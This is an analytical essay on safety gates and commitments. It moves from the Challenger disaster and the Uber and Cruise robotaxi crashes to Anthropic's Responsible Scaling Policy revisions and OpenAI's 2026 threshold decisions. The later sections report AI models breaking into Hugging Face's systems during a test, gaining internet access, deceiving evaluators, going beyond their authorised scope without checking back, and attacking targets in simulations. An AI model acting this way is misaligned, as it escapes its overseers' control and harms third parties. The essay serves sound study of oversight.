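The Commission blamed poor communication and managers who took growing risks because they had got away with it before. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion from much of the same evidence in *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She was looking for an organisation that had broken its own rules, and the Commission's report made NASA seem ideal. But she found in the archives that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and consistently followed it, as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

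Vaughan explains this as the normalisation of deviance: people come to accept departures from what a design should do because each one looks like only a small step from the last. Engineers found erosion, analysed it, and concluded that the rings could tolerate that much and a little more, so the next damaged ring fell within the accepted range. In a later chapter for a history of spaceflight published by NASA (2006), she adds that the warnings were easy to misread. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less, so a repair seemed to have worked. Eventually damage was so common that it looked normal.

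She also points out that NASA did halt flights to correct faults that plainly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. It put the schedule first only when the danger was ambiguous.

A gate's wording can create this fault. Suppose the freeway operator approves any software release whose cars enter closed lanes at most 10 per cent more often than cars running the last approved release. After ten releases at the limit, the cars could be entering closed lanes 2.6 times as often as at the start, even though the board had followed its criterion every time. A limit fixed at the original rate would have stopped the second release, if not the first.

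Vaughan's account fits the erosion figures better than an account of reckless managers does, because the damage was accepted through formal reviews. It fits the launch constraint less well, because Marshall broke a written rule by not reporting the constraint to the level above, whatever its managers believed about the danger. Vaughan attributes such gaps in reporting mainly to the organisation's structure, which left senior officials dependent on the project's own analysis.

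The disagreement affects what a company should do about its gates. If the NASA managers broke good rules, the remedy is to enforce them. If the rules let them relax the standard as they gained experience, stricter enforcement would have changed little, and NASA needed a limit that they could not relax because of a run of successful flights.

NASA's later history partly supports Vaughan. After 1986 it changed its reviews, brought astronauts into launch decisions and promised to put safety before the schedule. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The design did not allow for foam strikes, but shuttles had survived so many that NASA treated them as a maintenance problem. Engineers who asked for satellite pictures of the damage again had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

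### One operator instead of two

Uber had far fewer written rules to waive. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars, a modified Volvo that was driving itself, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to Bus & Motorcoach News. The employee in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was watching a video on a phone. Streetsblog reports that Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking, which the company said was incompatible with its system.

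Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. Other companies, including Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019). Uber said that the second person had mainly recorded what happened whenever the driver took over, and that staff could get this information from the car's logs afterwards. A second person could also notice that the driver was looking at a phone, but no criterion required Uber to show that one person would stay attentive alone. The group running the tests had no formal safety plan or separate safety division.

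In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's weak oversight as a contributing one. Uber's managers could have reviewed recordings of their drivers but rarely did, and removing the second operator made that failure more dangerous.

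Even a crude criterion might have helped. If Uber had decided to move to one operator only when recordings showed that drivers' glances away from the road lasting more than two seconds happened less than once an hour, somebody would have had to watch the recordings to apply the test.

There is less evidence of pressure at Uber than at NASA. The New York Times reported soon after the crash that Uber's cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona, and that the team was preparing a demonstration ride for the company's new chief executive. The NTSB attributed the weaknesses to an inadequate safety culture, which could have led to the same decision without any deadline. Uber had no criterion and took a risk it had barely examined, but the evidence that it did so because of the schedule is weaker.

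Arizona had let companies test self-driving systems without first submitting a safety plan. After the crash, the NTSB recommended that the federal regulator require a safety self-assessment from companies testing these systems, and NHTSA (2020) replied to that recommendation. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact. It sold its self-driving business to Aurora, another developer, at the end of 2020.

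### Cruise in the summer and autumn of 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, needed approval from two state regulators to expand in California. The DMV decided whether its cars could drive without anyone at the wheel, and the California Public Utilities Commission decided whether it could charge passengers. Cruise wanted to grow quickly. It was running driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin and preparing for other cities, and General Motors had told investors to expect $1 billion of revenue from it in 2025.

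On 10 August 2023 the CPUC voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, and the fire department had recorded dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of its crews. The majority approved the expansion mainly because the companies had met the permit requirements, which included a passenger safety plan but set no maximum for crashes or blocked fire engines. John Reynolds, a commissioner in the majority who had worked as a lawyer for Cruise, said that the data did not yet allow a comparison with human drivers but that he believed in the technology's potential to make roads safer.

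A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet in the city while the agency investigated. Cruise agreed. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

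The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The second claim was based on the department not having learned of the dragging at its first meeting with Cruise. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that staff had played regulators a video of the crash over a poor connection and relied on the video to show the dragging, which they did not mention aloud. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. Cruise was paying for the investigation, so the report's criticisms of the company are more convincing than the finding in the company's favour.

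The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that November. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company, and moved the remaining work into driver assistance for ordinary cars.

The law firm's report does not show that Cruise relaxed an internal criterion before expanding, but the firm was mostly investigating what Cruise told officials after the crash. The public record is clearer about the CPUC, which had explicit criteria. Cruise met them, but they did not measure what the fire department was worried about. A threshold for crashes might not have stopped the expansion either, since a car dragging someone it has just run over is far too rare to show up in a few million miles. California has since rewritten its permit rules.

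### Criteria that slid and accidents that never happened

The claim that undefined criteria loosen under pressure is about half right. Nobody had defined a safe joint temperature or the conditions for testing with one operator, and in both cases managers made the decision that suited their plans. But NASA had defined its redundancy requirement and its launch constraint, and these did not hold either. Mulloy had to get the boosters ready and could also excuse their faults, which probably mattered more than the wording of the constraint.

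A more basic difficulty is that all three cases are accidents. Governments hold inquiries when people die, but seldom when a rushed launch goes well. Suppose robotaxi companies make 200 decisions to expand, 160 of them under a tight deadline, and 5 per cent of each kind lead to a serious accident. Investigators will find that eight of the ten accidents followed decisions made under a tight deadline, even though the deadlines did not affect the accident rate. To tell whether pressure causes accidents, researchers would also have to study the 190 expansions that went well.

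On the night before Challenger's launch, NASA's managers made the mistake of comparing only the flights on which O-rings had been damaged. The temperatures of those flights ranged from 53 to 75°F, and the managers saw no pattern. When the Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights, the pattern was obvious. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose which comparison to make after seeing the results, but the engineers had also predicted the effect from the behaviour of cold rubber.

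Successful launches can make a risk look smaller than it is. Six shuttle flights returned safely after a launch constraint was waived. If each had carried a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of all six returning would still have been 53 per cent. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, compared the launch decisions to Russian roulette.

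Lambright's *Case Studies in NASA High-Technology Risk Assessment and Management* examines the decision to send Apollo 8 around the Moon in 1968, when the end of the decade was approaching and NASA's lunar lander was behind schedule. The flight succeeded, so pressure can evidently accompany good decisions as well as bad ones, but a single success is weak evidence of how risky the decision was.

Organisations under pressure also hold back more often than accident reports suggest. In early 1985, NASA cancelled a shuttle mission days before launch because the satellite on board had a fault, and it had to rearrange several later flights. Waymo took its cars off freeways in the spring of 2026 before any regulator ordered it to, and that autumn OpenAI withheld a model that had fallen short in safety tests. The organisations lost money or time by making these decisions.

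Publicly known no-go decisions are also a skewed sample, because outsiders mostly hear about one when a company had already announced the launch. NASA is unusual in making its scrubbed launches public and giving a reason for each. If a robotaxi company or an AI developer published a similar list, with every expansion it considered and the result on each criterion, outsiders could count how often it missed a criterion and went ahead anyway, and check whether it did so more often when a launch date was close. That would be a much better test of the effect of schedule pressure than any number of accident reports.

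## Anthropic's published commitment and its revision, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, though not a list of every launch it has considered. Outsiders can compare what the company promised with what it did as its models approached the policy's thresholds. The policy is voluntary and the company can amend it, so its history shows how far a public commitment restrains a company when nobody can enforce it.

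### A pause and its widening exception

Version 1 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic's models at the time needed ASL-2 safeguards, and a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. According to Anthropic (2026), Version 1 defined these levels in detail and deliberately left ASL-4 and above for later. The commitment to pause applied whenever the safeguards for a model's level were not ready.

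Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reproduces an early exchange about how firm the commitment was. A critic complained that nobody could tell when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and pointed to the pause language, in bold on the second page. He also cited a commitment that, before reaching ASL-3, the company would write the conditions for stopping after that level.

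Version 1 had one narrow exception, which GovAI quotes. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Version 2, from October 2024, replaced this with a much broader exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards might well meet that condition. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

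Version 2 also made the tests less specific, so the move from fixed criteria towards judgement had begun well before 2026. Anthropic had reviewed its first year under the policy and found four small departures from it, including a round of evaluations that was three days late and tests in one area that were not designed to show the required sixfold safety margin below the threshold (Anthropic, 2026). The new version doubled the interval between evaluations to six months and dropped both the sixfold margin and the fixed tests that Paul Christiano had praised. Instead, the company had to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself, and its reasons for the changes were sensible enough.

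In March 2025, version 2.1 removed the commitment Hubinger had cited to the critic, which was to define the next level's evaluations before reaching the current one. Anthropic said it removed the commitment because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. It reached ASL-3 two months later.

### The safeguards Anthropic built in May 2025

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its model's risk was low, though it had not established that the model was dangerous. The main protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block help with chemical or biological weapons.

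Holden Karnofsky, who had set out the if-then commitment in 2024, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy. He believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse in this area without a policy like it. The policy made this a public goal, so people in many departments had to help despite having other priorities. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the product and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to handle customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and cloud companies that sold access to Claude had to apply the same protection. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. His testimony is still fairly strong evidence that the policy changed what the company did, because he gave it while arguing for the policy to be replaced.

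He is less positive about security. The policy led the company to concentrate on preventing theft of its model weights, partly by limiting how much data could leave its network at once. He worries that this drew attention away from many duller improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 required stopping skilled employees from stealing the weights. Version 2.2 settled this on 14 May 2025 by excluding sophisticated insiders from the standard. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, not from theft by a few employees. That is plausible, but the amendment relaxed the standard in the same month that the company had to meet it.

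### Version 3.0 and the reasons for it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards as part of its own plans. Protecting model weights against government hackers, which the old policy would have required for more capable models, is now only an industry recommendation.

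Anthropic revised its commitment partly because its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so those tests no longer show whether the risk is low or high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear. Such studies also take so long that a stronger model is available before they finish.

A gate can still work when its threshold is ambiguous. If the company must show that a model is safely below the threshold, uncertainty counts in favour of more safeguards, which is how Anthropic handled ASL-3. The ambiguity did more damage to another aim of the policy, which was to persuade governments and other developers to act when a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic persuaded hardly anyone by saying it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed one.

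The difficulty of building the next safeguards explains more of the revision. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down nearly as much. The company could have defined ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

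Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because if a careful developer stopped and others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Anthropic concedes that the situation its policy describes "has not yet arisen", so the company gave up the commitment before it had to choose between pausing and breaking it.

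The old policy had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

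The timing looks bad but does not prove much, because Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, long before Opus 4.6, and Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging its work.

### Karnofsky's argument for achievable goals

Karnofsky's strongest evidence against the old policy is its effect on the people who assessed the models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to judge that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable decisions, but he considered the arrangement bad.

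Another drawback of the severe consequence was that it motivated staff less when they doubted they could meet the standard. Work towards ASL-3 had been urgent because people thought they could finish it. ASL-4 was so far out of reach that staff could either gamble on long-shot projects or make small improvements and hope the deadline never came. Karnofsky compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record.

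Version 3.0 therefore adds two documents. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that should be ambitious but achievable, and Anthropic publicly grades its own progress on them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, describes how dangerous the company thinks its models are. Staff should find it easier to report high risk because doing so doesn't automatically stop anything.

ASL-3 may also have succeeded because failure might have delayed a launch. Missing one of the Roadmap's goals would not. Karnofsky thinks most of the old policy's force came from everyone knowing that the company's leaders had publicly backed a goal, and that embarrassment and poor performance reviews will still motivate people, though he calls this an open question. Anthropic reported in April that it had already met two of the goals, but one was to launch some security research projects and the other was to complete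 an internal report, so this is weak evidence that it will meet harder ones.

The pressure Karnofsky describes is also a reason for someone outside the company to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. He favours outside review of the Risk Reports, but worries about giving a reviewer so much influence when few organisations have both the expertise and enough independence from Anthropic. Anthropic's employees have many friends in AI safety and may be major donors to the nonprofits that could do the reviews.

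### What outsiders thought Anthropic had promised

Many critics care less about whether version 3.0 is wise than about what people had been led to expect. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it was later tempted to break them. He says some told him the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that staff used the policy's apparent firmness to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to regulate.

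Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted much of this. He wrote that he and many colleagues had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they were, which "reflected pretty poor judgement and merits criticism". He disagreed about regulation, because the hope had been that governments would turn successful company policies into law. Hubinger has since said that he meant only that the conditions for a pause were clear, not that the company would never change them. Karnofsky points out that the policy always allowed revision, but he too holds Anthropic responsible for the impression that it was binding.

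Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change early rather than wait until it wanted to release a particular model. He still thinks the change broke a promise that people had relied on, and he now treats everything in the policy as a statement of intent. He shows that the old escape clause is only a partial defence, because it applied when another developer had passed a threshold or was about to, whereas version 3.0 lets Anthropic be the first to pass one.

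Both he and Habryka want Anthropic to lose some trust for making a promise it could not keep, but neither argues that it should have paused merely because it once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable.

GovAI's reviewers disliked version 3.0 at first but became more favourable as they studied it. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, although they had already doubted that it would pause. They also feared that some of the eleven other companies with similar policies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. In the end they preferred an honest policy to one that the company would not follow. If Anthropic had retained the promise to pause and used the escape clause, it would have been tempted to argue that its own models added little to the danger.

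GovAI also suggested commitments that Anthropic could have made on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. Competition from other developers does not explain why these are missing, since they would have taken few resources and would not have required a pause.

### Can a company bind itself with a policy it can amend?

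A commitment can still have value even if it can be amended. Parties to a contract can amend it too, but they need each other's agreement, while Anthropic can change its policy without anyone else's. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing the board. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. Kydland and Prescott wanted a two-year delay before new rules take effect.

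The trouble of changing the policy and the anger that follows are mostly what restrain Anthropic. Like a central bank that faces a penalty for abandoning its rule, the company will keep a requirement that is less burdensome than the penalty and drop one that is more burdensome. Anthropic's record fits this pattern. The policy did commit the company, but only to requirements it could meet without too much expense. Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards at what it calls a reasonable cost, and dropped the pause when the next level looked prohibitively expensive.

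Nobody knows how much revising the commitment hurt Anthropic. The rewrite took about a year of effort, but the company does not seem to have suffered commercially. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it had raised $141 billion and was profitable. The people who felt betrayed were mostly safety researchers and commentators, few of whom could reduce its revenue much.

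Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else in building a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are worse. These promises avoid the problem of stopping alone while rivals catch up. But Anthropic has to judge whether the conditions hold, and it warns that it will often lack the information to do so.

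### Four amendments in five months

Anthropic had taken 29 months to get from version 1 to version 3.0. It then amended the policy four times by 8 July 2026.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Changes that add oversight or clarity | Changes that allow more freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Defines the doubling as faster progress in AI capabilities, not more productive researchers | None of substance |
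| 3.2 | 29 April | The Trust may ask for outside review of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers | None |
| 3.3 | 26 May | The threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons covers harm on the scale of COVID-19, not only far beyond it | A model must be able to replace scarce experts, not just help a team significantly |
| 3.4 | 8 July | The company must disclose that it has redacted a Risk Report | Only 200 or more employees need see the full report, instead of all staff with regular clearance |

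Version 3.4 also changed the threshold for automated AI research again. Anthropic would now consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold would also be crossed if the company observed or expected AI capabilities improving at double the normal rate, plausibly because of AI's own contribution, and the trend seemed likely to speed up further. The pace would have to be double both the rate the company would expect without that contribution and the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much.

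For example, suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year and would have slowed to 5 without help from AI. If AI research assistants keep progress at 10, they have doubled the pace from what it would have been, but the threshold is not met because progress would have to reach 20. Anthropic excludes this case because steady progress may simply continue, and the company wants to detect the start of a rapid acceleration. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

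### What the Risk Reports revealed

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0. The second, 186 pages long, appeared in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after finding a previously unnoticed eleven-month classifier gap. Classifiers were the old policy's best achievement, so the disclosure weakens the case that the company had fully kept even the part of that policy it was able to carry out. Outsiders would probably not have learned of the gap without the report.

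In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because Anthropic revealed a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming. This supports Karnofsky's prediction that people will be more candid when an unwelcome finding does not force them to stop.

METR has reviewed parts of both reports. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the February report's section on automated research because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the August report and discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

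METR's later review of the August report found a more serious problem. The public version put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of 2, which would mean the company was still below its threshold. The private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under 2 and a higher true figure described as "plausible" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic thought, however, that its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

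METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. At that pace, two years of normal progress would take about 12.2 months instead of 12, a difference of less than a week, which no available measurement is precise enough to detect.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. Readers cannot easily check either view. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,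 to avoid helping other developers move faster.

### The threshold Anthropic declared in November 2026

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the securities filing in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. On 26 October, the company wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The filing did not identify the future models or give the expected acceleration.

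The day before, the company had written in its safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

The filing announced no pause. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Under its policy for this stage, Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether Claude is aligned, and internal attacks on its safeguards that find more weaknesses than its public bug bounties do. The company had put much of this in its Roadmap before it crossed the threshold.

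Even the requirement for outside review may not apply yet. The policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic based its determination on future models, so it can consistently maintain that it does not have such a model. But its plans for this stage include outside review of further Risk Reports, so it would be odd for the company to use that argument to avoid review.

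Under the old policy, the consequence would probably have been much more severe. GovAI notes that the threshold in version 3.0 was essentially the old policy's higher threshold for AI research, and Karnofsky understood that crossing it would require a pause or slowdown. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic has revised the definition since February and might have used its escape clause. Still, Anthropic has now declared that the threshold has been crossed and has carried on, although its critics expected the crossing to stop it.

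Karnofsky can reply that under the old policy the company might never have declared the acceleration. With a pause at stake, someone would have objected that 1.97 was below 2 and that no current model had clearly crossed the threshold. Anthropic instead declared it early, based on a forecast. Securities law may partly explain this. Investors can sue a company that leaves a material risk out of its prospectus, so Anthropic's directors had a reason to disclose the acceleration that did not depend on the Responsible Scaling Policy.

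## OpenAI's thresholds, pauses and withheld release in 2026

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before ever having to keep it. In 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, restricted one model, paused training twice and cancelled a release. The thresholds for dangerous capabilities that it had published long before account for only some of these decisions.

### High, Critical and the people who decide

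The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI set two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model is High if it would significantly increase an existing danger of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It is Critical if it would create an unprecedented kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development.

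In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. If a model meets either criterion, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

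But OpenAI had not yet written that standard, so it could end a halt by writing one. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also takes judgement. Staff choose indicative scores for the automated tests beforehand, then make a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and may accept residual risk. Top management also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. The board of directors can reverse a decision. The advisers cannot block one, so their refusal would not count as a zero in the formula for a mixed gate.

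The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60 per cent. OpenAI could go down to 70 per cent if it concluded that attackers would use the rival's model anyway.

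This clause is narrower than Anthropic's old one, which also applied when a rival was about to cross a threshold. But the advisory group considers other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so a careless rival can influence a decision without anyone invoking the clause.

### Twenty-five days from warning to clearance

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI stopped some of its research work immediately. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment.

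Astra, a forthcoming model, was not involved in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. However, the pause was narrower than the halt set out in the framework, because work that met the new requirements could continue.

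OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said its largest planned training run was on hold. It also promised to revise the framework, which it had described in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

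The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical, the first model at that level, and declared its safeguards sufficient for release.

The 2025 framework had said OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical threshold. Instead, the company announced the revision after the first warning about Astra and worked out what safeguards Astra needed while preparing to release it, which pre-commitment is supposed to prevent. The requirements may still have been better than any OpenAI could have written in 2025, because its engineers now had the model to test.

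OpenAI published some of Astra's test results but no pass marks, so readers cannot tell what score would have kept it from release. In tests that tried to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set of tests, which tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their task, Sol attempted an attack 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

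OpenAI did apply the capability threshold cautiously. The definition requires "many" hardened systems, but the expert tests OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. A company determined to avoid the Critical label could have argued that two systems were not "many". OpenAI was probably more willing to apply the label because it could still sell a Critical model, which is consistent with Karnofsky's argument about candour.

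### The bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September. On 20 September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

During that pause, on 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

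The framework's High and Critical thresholds all measure capability, so the bar was not one of them. The framework mentions deception as something that could undermine safeguards. One possible argument for trusting a capable model is that it has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming, but the framework gives no number for this. OpenAI had strengthened its alignment thresholds after the Hugging Face break-in, but *Path to Astra* does not give their values.

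Jain explained the decision by comparing GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the newer model did worse on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its actions. OpenAI may also have had an internal pass mark, but it does not appear to have published one. On the public evidence, the decision was a judgement based largely on the comparison between the models.

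Comparing a model with its predecessor is a reasonable way to notice problems but a poor fixed test. If two models behaved equally well and the evaluations were independent, the newer model would score worse on both evaluations about a quarter of the time by chance, so the size of the difference matters. The result also depends on how good the predecessor was.

On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a study of GPT-6 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, based on its own tests. If a rule had required each model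 to behave at least as well as the last, GPT-6 Astra would have passed on OpenAI's tests but failed on the institute's.

OpenAI planned to keep GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, the version before the later training that shapes its behaviour, and build future GPT-6 models from it. In product-gate terms, this was closer to "recycle" than to "kill".

### What stopped OpenAI each time

| Decision in 2026 | Immediate reason | Published threshold involved? |
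|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in training, disclosed 18 August | Break-in at Hugging Face | No |
| Restrictions on Astra, from 7 August | Tests could not rule out Critical capability | Yes |
| Pause in training and evaluation, 20 September to 1 October | A model gained internet access | No |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Poor results in alignment tests | No |

The restrictions on Astra are the best evidence that the thresholds worked. Astra had not attacked anyone, but OpenAI restricted it because of what it might be able to do. Without a threshold, the company might have waited until Astra caused an incident of its own.

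The break-in may have made OpenAI quicker to apply the threshold, since both happened within a few weeks of each other and staff who had just underestimated one model had reason to be careful with the next. But even without the break-in, it would have been hard to argue that Astra was only High. By September, it had a perfect score on a public test of building attacks from known flaws, and had found and used two previously unknown flaws during another test.

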